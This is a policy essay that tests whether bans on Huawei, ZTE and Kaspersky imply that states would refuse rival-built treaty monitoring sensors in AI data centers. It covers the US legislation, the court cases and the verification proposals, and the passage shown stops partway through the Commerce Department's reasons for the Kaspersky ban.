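# Bans on foreign telecom and security vendors, and whether states would accept foreign-built sensors in their AI data centers

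## The vendor bans, the proposed sensors, and the argument that links them

Vendor exclusion is a government rule that bars or removes a supplier's equipment or software on security grounds. Since the early 2010s, governments have most visibly excluded three companies. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, China, makes smartphones and the base stations, routers and switches that phone networks run on. In 2012 it overtook Ericsson as the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE, also Chinese, sells network equipment. Kaspersky, a Russian company, sells antivirus software and other cybersecurity products.

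Researchers who study how states might police a treaty on artificial intelligence have proposed putting monitoring devices inside the data centers that train and run advanced AI models, so that each country could check on the others. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each might have to accept equipment that its main rival had designed, built or at least approved. A government that orders Chinese antennas removed from its phone masts may well refuse to allow such equipment into its data centers.

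### Who has restricted what

The restrictions differ in scope and legal force. According to Engadget (2018), Australia was the first country to explicitly forbid its carriers to work with Huawei and ZTE, while the American ban at the time covered only government personnel, agencies and contractors. The Australian Government (2018) described a type of vendor and named neither company, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in its *Cyber Week Review* (2018). Australia had already kept Huawei out of its National Broadband Network in 2012, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government bans Huawei, ZTE from building 5G networks* (2018). Its position on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, had not changed by May 2025, when CISC (2025), the government's infrastructure security centre, published fuller guidance for carriers.

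The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced Britain's removal deadline in July 2020. The deadline gained legal force two years later, when ministers served notices on 35 network operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Canada took longer: the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne on telecommunications security* (2022) said that the government "intends to prohibit" Huawei and ZTE, and CTV News reported the deadlines in *Canada banning Chinese telecom giant Huawei, ZTE from 5G networks*. According to the Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025), the government was still waiting for the legislation that would let it enforce the ban.

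The US ban on Kaspersky covers private as well as public customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security set it out in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), and SiliconANGLE reported its two dates in *US bans Russian antivirus software maker Kaspersky over national security concerns* (2024). In November 2022, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, also went beyond government purchasing when it barred the sale or import of new Huawei equipment.

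A phone network has a core, which routes traffic and holds subscriber data, and an access network, which consists of the antennas and related gear that connect users.

| Country | Vendor | Year | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Huawei | 2012 | National Broadband Network | Telecompaper |
| Australia | Huawei, ZTE (unnamed) | 2018 | 5G networks | Australian Government |
| United States | Huawei, ZTE | 2018 | Government personnel, agencies and contractors | Engadget |
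| United Kingdom | Huawei | 2020 | No new 5G purchases after 31 December 2020; removal from 5G by end of 2027; earlier ban from the core continues | UK government |
| Canada | Huawei, ZTE | 2022 | Intended ban from 5G; 4G equipment out by December 2027 | CTV News |
| United States | Kaspersky | 2024 | No sales from 20 July; no updates to existing customers from 29 September | SiliconANGLE |

### Why a treaty might need devices inside the building

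A state that restrains its own AI work while a rival carries on may lose ground and gain little safety. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of AI systems that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A country that is alone in handling such systems carefully weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from everyone else's systems. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) conclude that states are much more likely to agree on rules that they can reliably check.

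The rules might cap the computation used to train a model, or require tests for dangerous abilities before a wide release. States could check some of this from outside. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and heat, and grid data can reveal unusually high electricity use. But as Baker and colleagues point out, finding a data center doesn't show what its chips are doing. Testing a company's public products also misses any model it keeps for internal use. These gaps explain the interest in placing instruments close to the chips.

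From here on, the *host state* is the state where a monitored data center is located. The *inspecting state* is the state, or the body acting for it, that relies on the monitoring to check that the host keeps the treaty. A *treaty sensor* is any device installed at a monitored site, under an agreement, to measure or record activity there.

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review, describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

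- security features inside the AI chips, which would log or certify what the chips compute;
- network taps;
- analog sensors;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary national intelligence work.

The sensor proposals cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. The taps and analog sensors are separate from the AI chips. One reason to prefer separate devices is that a monitor built into an AI chip would be hard to trust, because chip designers favor speed over security and the inspecting state may distrust the chip's whole supply chain.

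Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add simpler equipment (cameras, seals and monitored gates). They ask, in effect, how the United States and China could check each other under a bilateral agreement, and they assume considerable political will on both sides. Much of the advanced hardware in both papers does not yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined state.

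### What the devices would measure, and what a hostile one could do

A *network tap* copies data passing along a link between machines. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues sketch, taps would log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, including the small programs, called kernels, that the chips run. The inspecting state would re-run some of the kernels on computers that both sides had secured, then compare the logs with what the host had declared. The taps would have to sample because a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but engineers would first have to modify proprietary parts that move terabytes a second. Taps between servers would be easier to fit but would capture less. Nobody has yet worked out how to use the logs to prove that the machines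 ran only the declared code.

A tap would be the most useful of the proposed sensors to a spy, because the traffic it reads can include code, training data and parts of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Taps are also useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key, so the host may have to weaken a protection to use them. In one version, the tap could also send data to the machines. It would fill most of their memory with data, then check that they could return it, as evidence that nothing else was stored there. A hostile device with that access could presumably corrupt a training run.

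Scher and Thiergart discuss a device related to the tap but more powerful, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. In the version they consider most promising for the near term, engineers would place a secure processor next to an AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's operations, control which other chips it talks to, or require a licence that a regulator periodically renews, and an international authority could update its functions remotely. A hostile authority could stop the host's computing with these declared functions alone, without needing a hidden one.

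An *analog sensor* records a physical quantity such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emission. It does not read data. Its purpose is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which means estimating how much computing took place and checking that the host's declarations explain nearly all of it. One method starts from electricity. If $P(t)$ is the chips' power draw in watts and $e(t)$ the number of operations that they perform per joule, the total between times $t_a$ and $t_b$ is

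$$N = \int_{t_a}^{t_b} P(t)\, e(t)\, dt.$$

$P$ is fairly easy to measure, but $e$ is harder to determine because it varies with the type of calculation, clock speed, cooling and chip wear.

Another method counts the hours during which chips were active and asks how many of them the declared work accounts for:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}.$$

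Suppose a host declares a training run of $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations on chips that peak at $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour and reach half of that in practice. The run accounts for one million chip-hours. If the meters show 1.5 million, the host has half a million left to explain. Real utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, so the margin of error is wide and small violations could go undetected.

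An analog sensor that only measures therefore reveals how much the host computes and when, and a detailed power trace may also hint at whether the chips are training a model or serving users. That is useful intelligence, though far less useful than a copy of the model. However, Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions, the makers of either taps or analog sensors could build in hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The risk also depends on where the sensor is installed. A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, but metering each chip precisely may require a part between the chip and its power supply, and a part built for sabotage could conceivably cut the power.

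Scher and Thiergart propose cameras that would watch the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies them. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras. Baker and colleagues compare such cameras to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and would have inspectors check them on site. A hostile camera could also capture the layout of the building, the faces of staff and whatever is on their screens.

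Tamper-evident seals record only whether someone has opened a cabinet or casing. A genuine seal leaks almost nothing, although any object that a rival attaches to a server could hide electronics. Monitored gates track what enters and leaves the site, above all chips, and both sides would watch them. A rival could learn from them how fast the host is expanding, and an unfriendly inspector could hold up deliveries. Scher and Thiergart mention that the parties might also want to monitor the site's incoming and outgoing network traffic, which would bring back some of the worries about taps.

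### What a host would fear

One fear in these cases is spying. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some of the futures where countries need such a treaty, AI code and model weights will be among a government's most closely held secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Another fear is sabotage. Tight margins of error might require one device per chip, or millions in total, and a hidden command that reached many of them at once could do great damage. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues would take precautions such as keeping the devices off the internet.

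The third fear is dependence on a rival, which can arise without any hidden function. If a host's chips stop working when a licence lapses, the host depends on the licensing body to keep renewing it. Even where the host issues its own licences and the inspecting state only monitors, Baker and colleagues worry that someone could disable the few chips that approve the licences, and they suggest keeping backups in secure storage. A host might also rely on the other side for repairs, spare parts or updates.

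People who fear spying or sabotage usually describe the threat as a backdoor. A *backdoor* is a deliberately hidden way into a product, while a *vulnerability* is an accidental flaw. The Record, in *Huawei, ZTE banned from providing tech to Canadian 5G networks*, describes the chief concern in the Canadian case as holes "intended to allow quiet access" by China's government, that is, backdoors. Because the difference is the maker's intent, an examiner who finds a hole in a program may be unable to tell which it is, and an attacker can use either. Vulnerabilities are also extremely common, even in security products. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware.

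### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting refusal has five premises.

1. States exclude equipment because a rival government could compel its maker, whether or not anyone has found a fault. The Australian Government wrote in 2018 of vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", and Canadian ministers used similar words four years later. ECIPE, in *5G and National Security*, predicted that security screening would come to assess a foreign state's hold over its vendors rather than the vendors themselves.

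2. A rival's sensor would share what makes such equipment dangerous. It can send data out, much as installed products send their makers *telemetry*. Someone can change it after installation. And it sits close to what matters.

3. Inspection would not remove the danger. This is a claim about *assurance*, meaning justified confidence, from inspection and testing, that equipment does only what it should. It is also a claim about *mitigation*, any measure that lowers the risk of suspect equipment without removing it. The Australian Government reported that it had found "no combination of technical security controls" that would sufficiently reduce the risks in 5G.

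4. Major powers on both sides now apply this reasoning to foreign equipment generally, beyond the companies that they have named.

5. A state will decide as a treaty party what it decides as a buyer.

Therefore a state that excludes its rival's equipment would refuse its rival's sensors.

The first three premises extend the objection from phone masts and antivirus software to treaty sensors. Without the fourth, the objection might apply only to a few Western governments and a few companies, and a sensor from another maker might avoid it. The fifth goes beyond procurement. Unlike purchases, treaties normally involve *reciprocity*, meaning that each side accepts the same intrusion it imposes on the other. Wasil and colleagues expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive checks to vary with the tension between the parties and how much each fears advanced AI.

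The sections that follow test each premise in turn, beginning with the claim about compulsion and the American case against Huawei and ZTE.

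## Excluding a maker because of the government it answers to: Huawei and ZTE in the United States

The first premise is that a rival government's hold over a vendor is reason enough to exclude it. The United States is a good test of this premise because Huawei sued twice and American officials had to defend their reasons in court.

### What the House committee asked and found

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter to the US government, denying that its equipment was a security risk and asking for a full investigation. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence began one that November, and in October 2012 it published its *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* posed by Huawei and ZTE. The committee chose these two because they were the largest Chinese-owned companies trying to sell critical network equipment in the United States.

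The committee mostly asked who owned and financed the companies, what the Communist Party did inside them, and what work they did for the Chinese military. It did not try to review their products in detail, and said it lacked the expertise to do so. Huawei acknowledged that it had an internal Party committee but did not explain to the investigators' satisfaction what the Party committee did. The investigators also complained that ZTE gave no clear answers about research for military or government projects.

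The committee concluded that the two companies "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence" and posed a security threat. It recommended that government systems and contractors working on sensitive programs exclude their equipment, and it encouraged private firms to find other suppliers. It did not establish that either company had spied for China or built a backdoor on Beijing's orders. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020), noted that the committee had made no explicit finding of wrongdoing. Some of the evidence went into a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge how much it strengthened the case.

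Both companies objected at once. According to Converge Digest, a telecoms news site, Huawei saw an attempt to keep Chinese firms out of the American market. ZTE complained that the committee had looked at where vendors were based and not at whether their equipment was secure. That was a fair description of the committee's method, since the committee thought the vendor's home government was the right thing to look at.

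### What Section 889 forbids

Congress first wrote the recommendation into law in December 2017, when it barred the Pentagon from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment for nuclear command and homeland missile defense. The same act barred all federal agencies from using Kaspersky products. Eight months later, Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 extended the Huawei and ZTE restrictions to every executive agency and to their suppliers.

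Section 889 restricts agencies in three ways. Under Part A, an agency may not buy equipment, systems or services that use Huawei or ZTE telecommunications equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Under Part B, it may not contract with a company that itself uses such equipment in that way, even if the company sells the agency something else. An agency also may not spend grant or loan money on the equipment. Part A took effect in August 2019 and Part B a year later, according to *Section 889 Prohibition on Use of Covered Telecommunications Equipment by Federal Contractors* (Inside Government Contracts, 2020).

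The section also names Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, three Chinese makers of cameras and radios, but restricts their equipment only when it is for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. After consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI, the Secretary of Defense can add any maker of telecommunications or video surveillance equipment that he "reasonably believes" the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to.

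Part B has the widest practical reach. A contractor can lose its federal business over a Huawei router in an office that does no government work, because the use counts even when it is unrelated to the contract, according to JD Supra's *Update Huawei Ban and Section 889*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Industry & DoD Push for Delay in Implementing the Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020), written a month before the government issued its rule, reported that companies doubted they could comply at all and that the Pentagon's head of acquisition had asked Congress for more time. The firm also expected the prohibition to cover contractors' affiliates. Under the rule, bidders must state each year, after a "reasonable inquiry", whether they use the equipment, according to the Department of Defense's *Section 889 of the FY19 NDAA*.

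Part B applies to AI companies once they sell to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A developer with a government contract has to know whether the restricted equipment is in its own buildings, and probably whether it is in its landlord's, because Part B also covers the use of a service that depends on the equipment. Congress made an exception for services that merely connect to someone else's network, such as roaming. Since May 2021, cloud providers seeking FedRAMP approval, the security clearance for cloud services that federal agencies use, have also had to comply with Section 889, according to Microsoft's *National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA)*. So even without a general ban on Chinese equipment in private data centers, the companies most likely to host treaty sensors already have a strong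 commercial reason to keep it out.

Section 889 has exceptions that are important for sensors. It exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect users' traffic or reveal its contents. An agency head can grant a contractor a single waiver of up to two years to give it time to remove the equipment, and the Director of National Intelligence can grant a longer one in the interest of national security.

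### The argument from jurisdiction

American officials have rarely set out their whole case against the two companies in one place. It starts with the companies' ties to the Chinese state. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh 2021) describes Huawei's founder as a former engineer in the People's Liberation Army. Huawei replies that it is a private company owned by its founder and about 97,000 employees. Its American critics point to other kinds of dependence. In 2010 a group of lawmakers cited reports that Huawei had received tens of billions of dollars in export financing from the Chinese government, along with loans that it did not have to repay. In 2011 a congressional commission argued that some nominally private Chinese firms are open to state influence because they depend on favorable policies.

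The House committee already believed in 2012 that Chinese law would oblige Huawei and ZTE to cooperate with state security requests. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 made this easier to argue. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help.

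The Chinese government rejects this reading. Its Foreign Ministry has accused critics of quoting one article out of context, saying that Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights and interests of individuals and organizations. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said asking companies to spy on other countries was contrary to Chinese law and that China would not do it. In 2018 Huawei submitted to the FCC a declaration from two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, who argued that nothing in Chinese law authorizes the government to order a manufacturer to plant backdoors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse such an order.

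Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued in 2019 that the Zhong Lun declaration addressed the wrong question. He thought the important question was whether anything would stop the Chinese government from getting its way, and a company that received an improper demand could not expect an independent court to protect it. He saw the 2017 law as evidence of how the Chinese state views its relationship with companies, so his argument would hold even if the law were repealed. Other governments can also compel companies. A 2018 Australian law, for example, lets agencies require technology firms to help them access communications. But when the FBI demanded in 2016 that Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, Apple refused publicly and fought the order in court.

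Deliberate tampering is also hard to detect. The FBI warned in a 2015 note to industry that someone could alter the integrated circuits in routers and switches to include backdoors or "kill switches", which could disable the equipment on command. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade body, argued that product testing is better suited to finding equipment that is weak by accident than equipment that a state has deliberately altered for later use, and the FCC later relied on this distinction. The House committee had also considered testing in 2012, and thought that a flawed or incomplete evaluation might create a false sense of security. Passing a test is also weak evidence of what the maker might do under government orders five years later, when the two countries are close to war.

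If these steps hold, proof of a backdoor is unnecessary. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, made this argument to a Senate committee in February 2018, saying that letting companies beholden to certain foreign governments gain power inside American networks gave those governments the "capacity" to exert pressure on the infrastructure, to steal or modify information, and to spy undetected. A buyer worried about that capacity will not be reassured by a good record, because a company that China intended to use only in a crisis would have one too.

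That makes the argument hard to refute, which is a fair objection to it, because no evidence Huawei could produce about its own conduct would settle the matter. Defenders can reply that buyers often act on exposure without proof of bad intent. A bank, for example, may forbid one employee to control both sides of a transaction without suspecting anyone of theft. The analogy works only if the precaution costs little, as it did for most American carriers. The four largest did not use Huawei or ZTE equipment in their radio networks and had no plans to. The cost was much higher for small rural carriers.

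### What the courts decided

In March 2019, Huawei sued to have parts of Section 889 declared unconstitutional (Huawei, 2019). It mainly claimed that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that declares a named person or group guilty and punishes them without trial. Section 889 names Huawei, so the dispute was over whether the restriction amounted to punishment.

Judge Amos Mazzant ruled for the government in February 2020. He compared the restriction to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", a phrase from an appeals court's ruling against Kaspersky. Huawei remained free to sell to everyone else in the country. Congress had not declared it guilty of anything, and the House committee's failure to prove wrongdoing helped the government because it suggested that Congress was guarding against a future risk rather than punishing a past act. Mazzant acknowledged that some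 senators had talked about giving Huawei "the death penalty", but held that a few remarks did not show what Congress as a whole intended.

Huawei had also argued that Congress could have banned only equipment that failed independent security tests. Judge Mazzant found this alternative inadequate. He relied on the House committee's view that testing would "fall short of addressing security concerns given the breadth and scale" of the American telecoms market, and noted that Huawei had offered no evidence that evaluation had improved since 2012.

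The second case was about subsidies. The FCC distributes about $8 billion a year to support phone and internet service, much of it in rural areas. In November 2019 it adopted a rule barring recipients from spending the money on equipment or services from companies it had designated national security threats, and it provisionally designated Huawei and ZTE. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Huawei Technologies USA v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). The court did not decide whether the FCC had been right about Huawei, because it held that a challenge to the provisional designation had come too early, and Huawei's separate challenge to the final designation was still pending.

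The court upheld the rule but was not persuaded by all of the FCC's reasoning. Huawei pointed out that a ban on two companies ignores the risk from other suppliers that manufacture in China or buy parts there. The court agreed that the FCC's answer missed the point, but thought the flaw too small to overturn the rule. The FCC had estimated the cost at no more than $960 million and admitted that the benefits were hard to quantify. It argued that preventing a disruption of even 0.005% of the economy would cover the cost. The arithmetic is right (0.005% of $20.5 trillion is about $1 billion), but it does not show that the rule would prevent such a disruption. The court accepted the argument because judges defer heavily to agencies when benefits are intangible.

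The FCC went further than Congress by refusing to exempt equipment that cannot route or read data. Section 889 exempts such equipment, and commenters had asked the FCC to do the same. The FCC argued that a hostile maker could put malicious code into its minor products as well as its best-known ones, and might get around an exemption through "clever engineering". It added that a ban on everything a company makes would be simpler to enforce. The court thought the FCC had the stronger argument, "if just barely".

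These rulings establish that the US government may exclude a vendor because of its exposure to a foreign state. They are weaker evidence that the risk is real, because Judge Mazzant presumed that the statute was constitutional and the appeals judges asked only whether the FCC had acted reasonably.

### The objections

Huawei's defenders say that after more than a decade of accusations, nobody has publicly proved that the Chinese state ordered a backdoor in its equipment. This is still the most important gap in the record. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), claimed in 2013 that Huawei had shared with the Chinese state "intimate and extensive knowledge" of foreign networks it worked on. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2020 that, according to US officials, Huawei could secretly enter networks through interfaces meant for police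 wiretaps. Huawei denied this. The public did not see the underlying evidence in either case. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran and paid about $892 million, but breaking sanctions is different from spying on customers.

The most frequently cited concrete example is from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In January 2018 Joan Tilouine and Ghalia Kadiri reported in Le Monde that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years. Technicians reportedly noticed in January 2017 that network traffic peaked when the offices were empty. The organization then replaced its servers, and a search turned up microphones in desks and walls. Huawei had been a major supplier of the building's computing and network equipment.

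The evidence came from unnamed sources inside the organization, and no published technical report lets outsiders check it. China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd, and the chair of the African Union's commission also denied it. Huawei said that any leak had not come from its equipment. In 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with the company. The African Union's members had diplomatic and financial reasons to avoid a quarrel with China, so the chair's denial isn't conclusive either. Even if Le Monde was right about the transfers, its report does not show whether Huawei took part, another contractor did, or Chinese intelligence simply exploited a network that Chinese firms had installed. The distinction may not matter much for the argument from jurisdiction, but it does matter to anyone who cites the case as proof against Huawei.

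Another common charge is protectionism. The senators who wanted to put Huawei out of business gave this charge some support. So did President Trump when he said in May 2019 that Huawei might be included in a trade deal, since a government that considered a supplier an intolerable danger would presumably not offer to trade the restriction away. But the United States had no large domestic maker of mobile network equipment to protect, and the obvious beneficiaries were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. The FCC argued that Chinese state subsidies had distorted the market and that excluding Huawei would help competition. Commercial and security motives were both present, but the security reasoning doesn't depend on the commercial one.

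The hardest objection for Washington to answer concerns its own conduct. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked agency documents to journalists. In one of them, which Glenn Greenwald published the following year, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted routers and servers bound for foreign customers, installed surveillance implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on other documents that described an NSA operation inside Huawei's network in Shenzhen. The operation was partly meant to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, but the published documents do not show whether it found any.

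American officials can reply that the manufacturers were apparently not involved. Cisco, whose equipment appeared in the leaked photographs, complained to President Obama. That is a real difference between the two countries' companies, but it doesn't help a customer who received an altered router. It also weakens the case for company-based bans, because if a state can tamper with a product without the maker's consent, the maker's nationality is only a rough guide to which products are safe. The tampering also gives Beijing its own version of the argument from jurisdiction, with a documented example of a kind that Washington has never been able to publish about Huawei.

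### A sensor from a rival's state laboratory

If a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory designed a treaty sensor for an American data center, or an American one designed a sensor for a data center in China, much of the dispute about Huawei would not arise. The maker would be part of the government, so nobody would have to work out who really owns it, what its Party committee does, or how to read Article 7. The maker also could not offer Huawei's reassurance that spying would ruin its business. A cautious host would assume from the start that the rival's intelligence services had been able to influence the design.

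The first premise holds for the United States, and it applies more strongly to such a sensor than it did to Huawei. Whether a host would accept a particular device depends on which of the two American approaches it adopts. If it judges equipment by function, as Congress did in Section 889, a power meter that sees no user data may be acceptable. A network tap would not be, because its purpose is to make data visible, and neither would a FlexHEG processor that controls which chips can communicate. Cameras are a less clear case, because Section 889 also covers video surveillance equipment but its exemption mentions only telecommunications equipment. If the host takes the FCC's approach, it refuses everything from that maker, including the meter.

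Section 889 could also apply directly. If the Secretary of Defense listed the Chinese laboratory, an American AI company with a covered sensor in its data center might put its federal contracts at risk. It is unclear whether a company "uses" a device that a treaty obliges it to host. If the government wanted the treaty, the Director of National Intelligence could grant a waiver, or Congress could write an exemption when it approved the treaty.

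Judge Mazzant and the House committee rejected testing partly because the national phone network is large and complex, with many products and constant changes. A treaty sensor could be a single design with one narrow job, and both governments could examine it before anyone installed it. The host would also know that a rival built the sensor, so the host could plan for the worst and decide what to connect it to. Huawei's equipment, by contrast, had to carry its customers' traffic to work.

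## Products that report back and update themselves: Kaspersky

The second premise is that a rival's sensor would have the same dangerous features as excluded equipment. Two of those features are that the product sends data out and that its maker can change it after installation. Antivirus software has both by design, so the measures against Kaspersky show how much weight governments give them.

### How antivirus software works

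Antivirus software needs access to anything a malicious program might touch. It therefore runs inside the operating system's kernel, the core that controls the rest of the machine, with the highest privileges on the computer. From there it can open any file and watch or stop other programs.

New malicious programs appear constantly, so Kaspersky keeps sending its products new detection rules and, less often, new code. Users' computers also send suspicious files back for analysis through a cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), which gives the Commerce Department's reasons for the American sales ban, warned that Russia could use KSN to collect a device's location, its user's downloads and account names, and details of its hardware and software.

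The maker can turn such a product against a customer even if the version the customer inspected had no flaw. A detection rule might tell the program to look for a string of bytes found in a known virus. The maker could issue another rule that looks for a phrase used in secret documents, and the program would flag the matching files as suspicious and send copies to the maker, with no change to the inspected code. The maker could also send altered code to one customer and the normal version to everyone else.

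In October 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen NSA material from a contractor's home computer, apparently after finding it through his Kaspersky software. Kaspersky said that in 2014 its product had detected hacking tools on an American computer and uploaded an archive, which turned out to contain source code and documents with classification markings. It said that its founder and chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered the copy deleted and that nobody had passed it on. The public evidence does not show whether Russian intelligence saw the files. But even by the company's account, sensitive American files reached its servers while the product was working normally.

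### The directive, the law and the court

On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and begin removing them after 90. Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, explained the order to a House subcommittee that November. Her testimony, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (Manfra, 2017), cited some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, the power of Russian agencies to compel the company's help, and the broad access antivirus software has to the computers it runs on. She called the choice of an antivirus product a decision "ultimately based in trust", and the department did not trust Kaspersky.

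CISA's order, *BOD 17-01*, excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, as well as Kaspersky's threat intelligence and training, which need not run on a customer's computer. But it covered Kaspersky Private Security Network, a version of KSN that runs inside a customer's network so that files need not leave it. Stopping the outbound data was evidently not enough for an exemption, since antivirus software that uses the private version still has deep access and needs updates.

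Kaspersky (2017) denied having "inappropriate ties with any government" in a statement two days after the order and called the allegations unfounded. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2017) gave affected companies until 3 November to respond. The department confirmed the order in December, days before the President signed a wider ban passed by Congress. That law, Section 1634, took effect on 1 October 2018 and covered hardware, software and services that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". This included the embedded code that the order had left out, and the law had no exception for training or threat intelligence.

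Kaspersky sued, calling the law a bill of attainder, as Huawei would about a year later. In November 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against the company. Tatel (2018) wrote for the court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause provable harm. An expert had testified to Congress that Russian surveillance law could give Moscow access through Kaspersky even without the company's willing cooperation.

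Kaspersky argued that milder measures would have been enough. Congress could have set an expiry date, allowed the products on condition that the company stopped operating in Russia, banned its products but not its services, or left the matter to debarment, the procedure for excluding a contractor from future federal business. The court replied that each alternative would either protect the government less or do little to spare the company. Debarment, for instance, would have left installed copies in place. This matters because the software updates itself, so an old copy is as open to a hostile update as a new one.

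The company also said Congress had singled it out, since other software companies do business in Russia or have servers there. Tatel answered that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first. The court was reviewing a dismissal before trial and asked whether Congress had a genuine protective purpose. It did not find that Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence.

### What Kaspersky opened to inspection

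Kaspersky responded to the loss of trust with its Global Transparency Initiative. In October 2017 it promised independent reviews of its source code and internal processes, and "transparency centers" in the United States, Europe and Asia (Fortune 2017). In May 2018 it added that it would move data to Switzerland under an independent organization's supervision. It told Fortune (2018) that any access would be logged and that others could review the log.

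Kaspersky began processing European users' suspicious files in Zurich in November 2018 and opened its first center there. It finished the move for users in North America and much of the Asia-Pacific region two years later, according to its overview of the program. It now lists 13 centers, though it has closed the American one.

At a center, governments and business customers can read source code, detection rules and past updates. They can also build the program from its source code and compare the result with the version on sale. A match establishes *binary equivalence*, which means the software running on a device was built from the source code that the visitors inspected. This is real evidence that many software companies don't offer, but it applies only to the version checked that day, and the next rule or update may arrive within hours. A reviewer may also miss a deliberate flaw that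 looks like an ordinary mistake.

Kaspersky does not let intelligence or law enforcement agencies review its code if they have a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations. This presumably excludes some of the most skilled examiners, but the rule is reasonable because anyone who studies the code closely may find vulnerabilities to exploit. Treaty partners would face a similar problem, since a host that examined a sensor thoroughly enough to trust it might also learn how to fool it.

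Moving files to Zurich put them under Swiss law and made it easier to trace who had opened them. Kaspersky still decided what its software collected, and it had data centers elsewhere, including one in Moscow that its security certificate covers. In 2018 it also planned to move the assembly of its software and updates to Switzerland, but its published list of milestones shows only the data move as complete. Even if assembly had moved, the code would still have been written largely in Russia.

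Kaspersky's audits did not cover everything its critics were concerned about. An outside accounting firm checked whether the process for writing and releasing detection rules was safe from unauthorized changes, but a change that the Russian government ordered and managers approved would count as authorized. Kaspersky also publishes the number of government requests it receives. In the first half of 2026 it received 64, from Brazil, France, India, Russia and South Korea, and approved them all after legal checks. It said that 63 of them concerned non-personal technical information. A secret order to tamper with an update would be very unlikely to appear in such a report.

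A study commissioned by the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce in Austria compared 14 security vendors on transparency and accountability. Kaspersky came first, meeting or exceeding the benchmark in 57 of 60 categories. The United States banned Kaspersky even though it was more open than its competitors.

### Why the Commerce Department rejected the mitigations

The Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's American sales in August 2021. Commerce proposed a ban in October 2023, and Kaspersky offered measures to reduce the risk in January 2024. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the final ban in June 2024, its first under a 2019 executive order on foreign technology in supply chains, according to the law blog International Trade Insights (2024).

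The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three grounds for the ban. Its detailed answers to Kaspersky's offers are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders know the offers only in outline.

- **Russian control.** Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It offered two changes to its American operations and staffing. The bureau replied that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still be able to reach the systems that served American customers.

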